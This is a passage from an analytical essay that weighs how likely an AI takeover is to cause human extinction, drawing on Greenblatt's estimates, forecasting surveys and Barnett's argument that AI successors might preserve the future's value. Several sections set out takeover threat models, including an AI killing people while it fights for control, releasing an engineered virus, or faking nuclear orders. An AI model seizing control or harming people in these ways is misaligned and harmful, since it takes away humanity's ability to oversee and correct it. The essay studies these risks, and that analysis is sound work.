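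Yudkowsky and Soares list many ways in which a small concern for people could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes. These examples aren't predictions, but they do show that a good outcome is a narrow target. People are alive in several of them, though, so they support the claim that a takeover would ruin humanity's future much better than the claim that it would kill everyone. To argue for extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely more on their first reason, that the AI would probably not care at all, or else count the editing as a kind of death.

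A reader in the same discussion objected to Greenblatt's inference that someone who cares slightly about something will spend a small share of their resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. A billionth of everything the AI could reach might still be an entire galaxy, which the AI would have other uses for.

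Suppose an AI values each human life at 1 and each star it can use at 1,000 (an example adapted from another reader's). It then values eight billion people as much as eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to save them. But if saving them means giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it will let them die. It will do so even though the galaxy is a tiny fraction of the total, because it compares absolute amounts.

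Greenblatt replied that he meant a different sort of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of whatever it has, even after it learns how much that is. He finds this natural because people behave this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. His critics answered that human behaviour is a poor guide to systems produced by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success at its tasks.

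*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* supports Greenblatt's side, arguing that training on human writing, or half-successful attempts to give an AI good values, might leave it about as well disposed to us as we would be to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Humans probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took almost no resources and was completely safe. A reader of Greenblatt's notes was less sure that humans respect other minds in this way, and imagined a planet of conscious beings whose highest ambition is to build a machine that will turn them and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. Both views of humans can be right, since we approve of what the octopuses want but not of what the paperclip-makers want. This is not very reassuring, because we can't tell which of them we would resemble to the AI.

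Aliens who traded for humans might prefer frozen specimens or a pleasant zoo to people living as they choose. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that the humans themselves considered as bad as death. One of his critics thought aliens might care about such a wide range of things that they were unlikely to want exactly what living humans want.

Greenblatt's result depends most on his 85% estimate of the chance that an AI would have at least a weak motive to spare people. One reader of Redwood Research's version accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance of such a motive, from all sources including trade, at no more than 10–15%. Using 15%, and the same 20% allowance for failure, a weak motive saves humanity from industrial expansion 12% of the time instead of 68%. None of the participants has much evidence for their estimate. Present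 AI models often behave kindly to people, but the argument was not about their behaviour, and they have never had to choose between sparing people and gaining a galaxy's resources.

### Killing people in order to win

An AI's slight concern for people protects them much less while it is still fighting for control, because it would not risk defeat to save them. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes considered killing during this struggle by far the most plausible route to extinction. An AI only a little more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, it could release an engineered virus to end these threats.

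Greenblatt answered that coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that their planners often have good reason to avoid killing. Early mass killing could provoke a fiercer response, while an AI that waited could build power gradually. Other readers pointed out that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, or at least to avoid sanctions, and that an AI would need neither subjects nor trading partners. For this reason, I would not put much weight on the comparison with coups, but the point about provoking a response does not depend on it.

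But a takeover could kill most people without killing everyone. An AI that had killed nine people in ten might gain little from hunting down the rest, and once it was secure, even a weak motive to spare them could be enough. Greenblatt estimated that the takeover itself would kill a quarter of humanity on average, but with only a 5% chance of extinction. Another reader suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking orders, but Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

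In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks such intermediate outcomes are unlikely. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very fast. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a third or a half of the passengers.

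Levin estimates a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligent AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures with no takeover. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, far more than Greenblatt does. That number would fit if takeovers make up the 29% and the 8%, and those in the 8% kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. On that reading, 78% of takeovers end in extinction or a zoo.

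Levin's 78% includes outcomes where humans survive in zoos, so it is an upper limit under an extinction-only definition. The airliner comparison is also weakest here, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could choose how many people to leave alive, whereas nobody on the ground decides how many passengers survive a crash.

### Christiano's split and an older study

In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. By "most" he meant more than half, so his probability of extinction from takeover was at most 11% and presumably lower. He gave another 9% to most people dying for other reasons within ten years of powerful AI, for example in more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in that period at 46%, a figure that also includes outcomes such as a permanent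 dystopia.

Christiano's estimates therefore imply that half of takeovers would kill most people, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths. Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and should be read as having about half a significant figure. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought the most likely cause of death was conflict between powerful AI systems, in which a system that expanded a few days faster could win a much larger share of the resources. He thought complete indifference to humans was a possible but less likely cause.

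Freitas-Groff found a much wider gap between AI control and extinction, using only historical comparisons. The study, also from 2023, compares superhuman AI with examples such as the rise of more intelligent species, earlier inventions, governments and companies, and the AI systems of the time. Depending on how one combines these comparisons, the average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is about 0.03% to 4%, and AI would control an average of about 16% to 26% of humanity's resources. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two ranges.

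The gap does not appear in every comparison. People who worry about AI often compare it to the arrival of a much more intelligent species, and for that comparison the study's weighted averages are close, at 6.7% for the share of other species driven to extinction and 6.0% for the share of resources captured. The high figures for control include the share of resources that governments and companies control, at 20%, and an extrapolation of how much of the economy AI could automate, at about 30%. The second is a weak measure of takeover, because AI could do 30% of the world's work without taking control of anything.

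The low figures for extinction have a problem too. No invention has ever killed everyone, so the estimate from past inventions depends heavily on what one assumes before looking at the record. On the study's assumption, after *n* threatening inventions with no extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5/(*n* + 1).

This gives about 6% if we count seven such inventions and 0.6% if we count 81. There is no agreed list of inventions that once seemed threatening, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that choosing them is subjective, so the study is weak evidence for the size of the gap between control and extinction.

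### Captives, uploads and slow extinctions

Whether a takeover causes extinction also depends on how extinction is defined. Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years because of it. People living in shelters on a ruined planet are not extinct, however little freedom they have. If the AI stops them from having children, the last of them will die within about a century, and the takeover counts. If it allows just enough births for the population to last 400 years, the takeover does not count, although the AI has ended humanity in both cases. Some forecasters instead treat fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, so they would count a takeover from the start if the AI kept fewer people than that alive in captivity.

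Greenblatt's definition of death is broader than the usual one. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, he would count them all as dead, even if their bodies stayed healthy. He counts an upload as survival if the person agreed to it or would be content with it after reflection, and otherwise as death. If humans make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very different, he does not count that as extinction.

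Consent to being uploaded can be hard to judge. One reader imagined an AI that leaves people to choose between death, a basic shelter and a very comfortable life as an upload. Most might choose the upload, but it is doubtful that they would be choosing freely. Another reader noted that many religious people would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than dying. An AI could also store uploads without ever running them, and Greenblatt agreed that people whose uploads never run again are dead.

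In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible way they know of for humans to live on after an AI takeover. The AI keeps records of the people it killed, its probes meet aliens, and the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. It would then be debatable whether "everyone died" was technically true.

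A purely biological test would be easier to apply, since it depends only on whether any *Homo sapiens* is alive. But it would count a world of eight billion contented uploads as extinction, and it would not count the eight billion people with rewired brains. Greenblatt's test gives more sensible answers in both cases, but it is harder to apply because it depends on what people would endorse on reflection. He originally thought the treatment of uploads made little difference to his numbers, but when he later revised them, he attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

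### Why a ranking can change when priorities do not

Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if a takeover has a 10% chance of causing extinction instead of a 90% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance much higher than he does, but they also have little patience for the details. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare debating ever narrower scenarios to playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic. All three think that humanity would lose most of its future in a takeover even if some people survived.

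Suppose extinction is a loss of 100, and a takeover that leaves survivors without power is a loss of 90. The average loss from a takeover is then 91 if 10% of takeovers kill everyone, and 99 if 90% do. Going from 10% to 90% strengthens the case for preventing takeovers by less than a tenth, but it makes nine times as many of them count as existential catastrophes under an extinction-only definition. That could easily move AI ahead of another hazard in a ranking based on that definition.

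The example depends on how bad the takeover with survivors is. For someone who cares only about the deaths of people now alive, a bloodless takeover might count as a loss of nearly 0, and the average loss would then rise almost in proportion to the number of people killed. The difference can also affect what people work on. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that some measures could reduce these deaths without preventing an eventual takeover. Such measures are worth much more to someone who wants to save as many lives as possible than to someone who mainly cares about who controls the future.

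## If mass death or collapse counts: how forecasters' rankings change

People who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to count disasters that fall short of extinction. If a pandemic or a nuclear war killed four billion people, a later recovery would not help the dead. On this view, killing half of humanity is about half as bad as killing all of it. The case for counting a collapse is similar. People who lost electricity, medicine and modern farming would live short, hard lives, and many would starve, even if civilisation recovered three centuries later.

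A mass-death definition is about as easy to apply as an extinction-only one, because we would know within a few years of a disaster whether it counted. Its main weakness is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, dying within five years, a war that killed 9% would not count, and neither would a famine that killed 12% evenly over ten years. Many people also think the word "existential" should be kept for something worse, as Bostrom did when he put recoverable disasters in a separate category. But the label does not affect which hazard is most likely to reach a given death toll. Two surveys have asked the same group of people about several death tolls.

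### The 2008 Oxford survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the results of an informal questionnaire for people at a conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone, before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
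|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. By their estimates, AI ranks seventh of eight risks for killing a million people and joint first for killing everyone.

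The median forecast for AI is 5%, both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Apparently many participants thought that if a superintelligent AI killed a billion people, it would probably go on to kill the rest.

Sandberg and Bostrom recommend treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They do not say how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may worry about them more than most. The questions also asked participants to estimate total deaths from AI, but only deaths in the single biggest engineered pandemic. If anything, this difference understates the lead of engineered pandemics at the lower thresholds, because several pandemics could together kill a million people.

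### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for the period up to 2100:

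| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |

Like the 2008 participants, the 2022 superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction but not for mass death. The 2008 participants put engineered pandemics above AI for mass death, whereas the superforecasters put nuclear weapons above it and engineered pandemics below it. The superforecasters thought AI was almost three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause a catastrophe, and 38 times as likely to cause extinction. Adding natural pathogens to engineered ones brings the total for catastrophe to 1.8%, still slightly below AI.

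Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

The experts' figures are harder to compare across hazards, because each hazard had its own specialists. Bridget Williams, also writing with the institute, reports that every group considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either outcome. However, pathogens rank above nuclear weapons for extinction if we take each hazard's figure from its own specialists. The biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from all pathogens at 1.01%, while the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear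 weapons was 0.55%, according to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement. I would not read much into this, because only seven biorisk experts contributed to the 1.01% figure.

Forecasters also had much less chance to debate pathogens than AI or nuclear weapons. For AI and nuclear weapons, participants worked through four stages, wrote out their arguments and debated them in teams. The organisers kept the pathogen questions out of the main tournament because they worried that a detailed discussion of how a pathogen could kill billions might inspire someone to try it. Participants answered those questions only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without writing down their reasons. Seventy-three superforecasters and the seven biorisk experts completed the later survey. The lack of debate may not have mattered much, because few people changed their minds about the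 hazards they did debate.

Because the institute couldn't reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, it asked them to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and gave higher scores to those who came closest. It also offered prizes for good written arguments. Predicting other people's opinions is a reasonable substitute for predicting the truth only if those people are good forecasters. The superforecasters predicted others' answers better than the experts did, but only because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because many of them already knew each other's views.

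The best scorers in both groups tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Their median for catastrophe was 1.82%, only slightly below the overall figure.

Estimates this small can also depend on how people are asked to express them. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even a far smaller effect could change the exact figures, but it would not change the ranking if it lowered every figure in the same proportion.

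### Why a stricter threshold favours AI

The chance that a hazard causes extinction is roughly the chance that it causes a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe goes on to kill everyone:

P(extinction) ≈ P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe).

In both surveys, AI has a relatively low probability of causing mass death, but a high probability of causing extinction if it does. This second probability is high enough for AI to catch up with other hazards on extinction risk. We can roughly estimate it by dividing each hazard's median for extinction by its median for mass death, which meant a billion deaths in the 2008 survey and the death of 10% of humanity in the 2022 survey.

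| Hazard | 2008 participants | 2022 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | 18% |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1.9% |
| Natural pandemic | 1% | 0.2% |

The AI experts' 2022 figures give 25%. The superforecasters' percentages are all much lower than the 2008 participants', but AI has the highest percentage in both columns, at least five times the next highest.

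The tournament teams' written arguments help explain this. Hadshar quotes several that stress how hard it is to get the population below 5,000. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes that have no contact with the rest of the world and don't depend on it. One team noted that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive even the worst bioweapon. An AI could at least look for these people, but the same teams doubted that it would bother. One team expected an AI to leave remote tribes alone because, like raccoons, they would pose little or no threat to it.

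Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill the remaining people without trying to. For example, it might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. That would kill even the tribes in the Sahara and the Amazon, and it is hard to see how a pathogen could do the same.

The percentages in the table are ratios of medians, not true conditional probabilities, because the person with the median answer to one question may not be the person with the median answer to the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 5% respectively. The medians are 5% and 0.9%, so the ratio is 18%, the same as for the superforecasters. But the forecasters think a catastrophe would lead to extinction 90%, 2% and 50% of the time, so the median of their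 views is 50%. The formula above also has a small problem, because the population could shrink to almost nothing over many centuries, for instance if birth rates stayed slightly too low, without 10% of people ever dying within five years.

It is better to ask for the conditional probability directly. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on the forecasting website Metaculus asks users to estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%. The combined forecast of 241 users was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. This is much higher than the superforecasters' 18%, partly because the test is easier to meet, since a 95% reduction would leave about 400 million people alive. The forecast also fits Metaculus's separate estimates from around the time of the tournament, which were 3.99% for an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people and 1.9% for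 one that kills over 95%. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives 48%.

### A takeover without a collapse

Both surveys set their thresholds by the number of deaths or survivors, so neither shows how the hazards rank under a collapse-based definition. The Forecasting Research Institute did try to define collapse in a 2023 study of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse beginning before 2100. An unrecoverable collapse had to keep the world's annual output below $1 trillion, roughly a hundredth of its current level, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a median forecast of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

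This definition covers surprisingly few AI takeovers. The bloodless takeover described earlier would not count, because neither output nor population would fall. Even if only output used by humans counted, spending just a dollar a day on each of eight billion people would come to about $2.9 trillion a year, well above the limit. A takeover that killed all but two million people might not count either if the AI systems ran the factories without human workers, because the population would still be twice the minimum.

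One critic of the study, who expected most takeovers to leave a growing economy and a fair number of survivors, thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI takeover. The researchers had originally wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but they could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether a dystopia was unrecoverable or whether humanity's potential was gone. I sympathise, since a forecasting question needs an answer everyone can agree on afterwards. But the definition they used fits AI takeover worst, and that is the hazard many of the worried participants had in mind.

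A gradual loss of control fits even less well. It may involve no single decisive incident, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, and output might never fall in any year.

We could instead define collapse as humans no longer running civilisation. Every takeover would then count, including a bloodless one, but so would a peaceful handover to AI systems that humans had chosen as their successors. This definition is closer to a potential-based one than to the usual idea of collapse, which involves ruined cities and failed harvests.

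A third option is to count temporary collapses. An AI might destroy power grids and ports while fighting for control, then rebuild them for its own use ten years later, which would count under this looser version but not under the strict one. But a nuclear war or pandemic would also count much more easily, because it would no longer have to prevent recovery. I suspect the looser version would raise other risks relative to AI, for the same reason that a lower death-toll threshold does.

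The 2023 study also shows how much a definition can affect disagreement. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' median was eight times their figure for extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI, while the worried group's was only 1.6 times theirs. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics mostly thought that any disaster would take longer and was less likely to kill everyone, but they were not confident that AI would turn out well.

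### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The 2022 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the first 38 questions with known answers and finds that participants badly underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

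This does not prove that the more worried participants were right about extinction. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. But it does matter for the ranking, because the participants' estimates depended on how soon they expected advanced AI. After the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the later survey.)

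The institute did not ask how the same assumption would change the chance of mass death. However, the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe would only have to rise from 2.13% to just over 4% to exceed their figure for nuclear weapons. If it rose as much as their figure for extinction did, it would reach about 9%. Faster progress in AI could therefore put AI first under a mass-death definition too, unless it raised the chance of nuclear war by a similar amount.

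Newer forecasts point in this direction. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to ask experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

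| Experts' median forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | About 67% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of that total to AI, so AI ranks above any other single hazard under a mass-death definition. With slow progress, AI accounts for about 30% of the total. AI would still rank first if the other 70% were split evenly among many hazards, but not if a single hazard such as nuclear war made up most of it. The panel did not give separate figures for pandemics or nuclear war, so we can't tell whether AI ranks first with slow progress.

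AI's rank therefore depends on which scenario is closer to the truth, and recent progress looks more like the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups have raised their expectations of AI's impact since 2025, the superforecasters by more. In spring 2026, both groups' median forecasts were that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

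The panel's figures cover all AI-related catastrophes, though, not only takeovers. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, some forecasters would probably count it as AI-related. Several argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others regarded the main non-AI hazards as substantial risks in their own right. AI's two-thirds share may therefore include some engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that people would otherwise count separately, and the share for takeover alone must be smaller.

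*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a Metaculus forecast from March 2026 that put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. As in the earlier surveys, AI ranks first when the definition requires nearly everyone to die. The paper wrongly describes Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction alone.

Surveys of AI researchers are larger but less useful for this comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A different group of 655 estimated the probability for only the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

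These questions combine extinction and disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10% might mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that people survive but are disempowered, or the reverse. The same researcher's estimate for mass death could be lower than 10%, if most takeovers killed few people, or higher, if AI were likely to cause disasters from which humanity recovered. The survey also did not ask for comparable estimates for pandemics or nuclear war.

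Other researchers have since reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably unusually worried about it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the question. The models learned from human writing, so I would not treat their answers as independent evidence. Their answers are also ambiguous in the same way as the humans' answers.

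The team behind the 2023 survey ran it again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which listed the results as coming soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could favour this because they fear extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of control, so the result does not show how they would rank AI under each definition.

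## If lost potential counts: is rule by valuable AI a loss?

Under a potential-based definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on the future that follows, not on the death toll alone. The case for ranking AI first under this definition assumed that AI systems that seized power would use it for things of little value. But if they built a civilisation full of intelligent beings with good lives, they could kill every human and still leave most of the future's value intact. Neither Bostrom nor Ord limits the potential that matters to *Homo sapiens*, so under both definitions it matters what sort of beings take over.

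Greaves gives a philosophical basis for this view. She thinks human extinction would plausibly be far worse than the extinction of any other species on Earth, even from an impartial standpoint, because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to increase their population, raise their living standards and perhaps settle other planets. Neither reason depends on human DNA. If AI systems that replaced humans were both sentient and intelligent, she argues, the replacement need not be a catastrophe. She says the same about a competing species that evolved and replaced humanity.

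Greaves suggests in a footnote that even an AI that feels nothing could preserve what matters fundamentally, which is that large numbers of beings have good lives throughout the long future, because it could create those beings. This is possible, but the AI would have to want such beings to exist, or have a use for them, and also treat them well. Humans have created billions of farm animals because they had a use for them, and this has not guaranteed the animals good lives.

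### The asteroid and the takeover

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, applies a similar idea to the usual argument for putting extinction risks above almost everything else. That argument comes from Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Faster technological progress might save a few billion lives, but a civilisation that spread through space could eventually support more than 10²³, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than the faster progress. Barnett objects as follows:

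1. A giant asteroid would kill everyone and could also prevent complex life from evolving again and spreading through the universe. All of those future lives would be lost.
2. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably still exist afterwards.
3. They would probably build a civilisation of their own, which could spread through space as a human one might have done.
4. So a takeover is a "catastrophe of replacement". It may kill eight billion people, but it need not prevent an astronomical number of future lives.
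5. Therefore the argument from astronomical stakes applies to the asteroid but not to the takeover.

Barnett still thinks that the death of everyone alive would be an absolute disaster, but he wants to weigh that risk against the lives that advanced AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay in AI development if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which would save 800 million lives on average. He would not accept a ten-year delay to cut the risk by one point, because that would save 80 million lives on average while nearly a billion people died of diseases and ageing that faster medical progress might have prevented. One reader replied that new drugs take at least seven years to be approved, even if AI invents them instantly, so a delay might cause fewer deaths than Barnett thinks.

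In 2025, Barnett compared replacement by AI to the way each generation replaces the last. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and people with somewhat different values will inherit the world. Barnett suspects that people who find replacement by AI much worse are attached to the human species as a category. Two scenarios illustrate the point. In the first, everyone lives for another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and entirely new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to prefer the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

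They probably would, but the first scenario also gives them ninety-eight more years of life and a much better death. To find out how much people value humanity's survival, we would have to keep the years and the manner of death the same and change only who came next. The example does show that most people would refuse to make some sacrifices, even to preserve the species.

### How this would demote AI

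Suppose again that humanity's present prospects are worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If AI systems took over and built a future worth 60, the loss would be 40%, too small to be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's 50% or 90% threshold. A pandemic that killed everyone would be a 100% loss and count under both. If every takeover led to such a future, an AI takeover could be ten times as likely as a pandemic that killed everyone and still rank below it as an existential risk.

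In practice we don't know what kind of future AI systems would build. Suppose 60% of takeovers would lead to a worthless future and 40% to one as good as humanity's own. There are two ways to apply the expected-value definition:

- We can assess takeovers in general. A takeover leaves 40 on average and removes 60, so every takeover counts under the 50% threshold and none counts under the 90% threshold.
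- We can wait until we know which kind of AI has won. Then 60% of takeovers count under both thresholds.

Two people with identical beliefs could therefore report different probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their probabilities would not differ for a pandemic that killed everyone, because it would leave nothing of value under either definition.

Barnett's argument also applies only to AI systems that can manage without people. Toby Tremlett, another reader of the essay, pointed out that somebody could use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could maintain its own power supply. If the weapon killed everyone, the power plants would fail and the AI would stop too. No successor would remain, so this disaster would be much more like the asteroid.

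Another reader questioned the asteroid side of the comparison. If humans die out, aliens may settle the parts of space humans would have reached, so even an asteroid or a pandemic might only replace one civilisation with another. But this would reduce the loss only if aliens are close enough to arrive and their civilisation would be a good one. After a takeover, at least the first condition is met, because the successors are already on Earth.

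### Small differences in a very large future

David Denkenberger replied to Barnett that the stakes remain astronomical unless an AI-run future would have almost exactly the same value as a human-run one. A difference of less than one part in a billion would outweigh the lives of everyone now alive. He thinks the two futures are extremely unlikely to be that close in value.

Barnett answered that this assumes humans who prevent a takeover will keep control for billions of years. If they only delay losing control, they gain a little more time on Earth, and the rest of the future is the same. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but said that even a small chance of keeping it would be enough, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose a human-run future would contain 10²³ good lives and an AI-run future 0.1% fewer, a difference of 10²⁰ lives. Even if preventing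 a takeover had only a one-in-a-billion chance of securing human control permanently, it would add 100 billion good lives on average, more than ten times the number of people alive today.

This is a good reply to Barnett's claim about priorities, but it does not restore AI takeover to the top of the ranking. A takeover that leaves 99.9% of the future's value is far from an existential catastrophe under Greaves's thresholds, even if the missing 0.1% amounts to 10²⁰ lives. Some people also think AI would make better use of the universe than humans would. If its use would be even 0.1% better, the same arithmetic makes it astronomically important not to prevent a takeover.

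Barnett's point about delay has a surprising effect on the expected-value definition. Suppose a human-run future is worth 100 and an AI-run one is worth 20, and there is a 90% chance that AI will take over sooner or later. Humanity's present prospects are then worth

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28.

A takeover today leaves 20, so it removes 8 of the 28, or about 29%, which is too little to count under either threshold. A pandemic that killed everyone today would remove all 28 and count under both. So the more certain someone is that AI will eventually take over, the smaller the loss from any particular takeover. This seems wrong, because the most pessimistic people would have to stop calling a takeover an existential catastrophe. We could avoid the problem by measuring losses against the best future humanity could still achieve, but that brings back Greaves's problem of the dictatorship with a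 1% chance of overthrow.

### Successors that feel nothing

The most common objection to Barnett is that AI systems might not be conscious. They could fill the galaxy with factories and laboratories in which nobody enjoyed anything. Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. If only conscious beings can have good lives, and the AI systems did not create any, this future would contain no good lives, just like the one after the asteroid.

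Barnett thinks this objection treats biological material as special without justification. He has argued that consciousness is probably not rare, because octopuses and humans both seem to have it even though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. He also notes that leading scientific theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way. The octopus example shows that very different brains can be conscious, but it is fairly weak evidence that software can be, since octopuses, like humans, are animals with nerve cells that evolved to find food and avoid injury.

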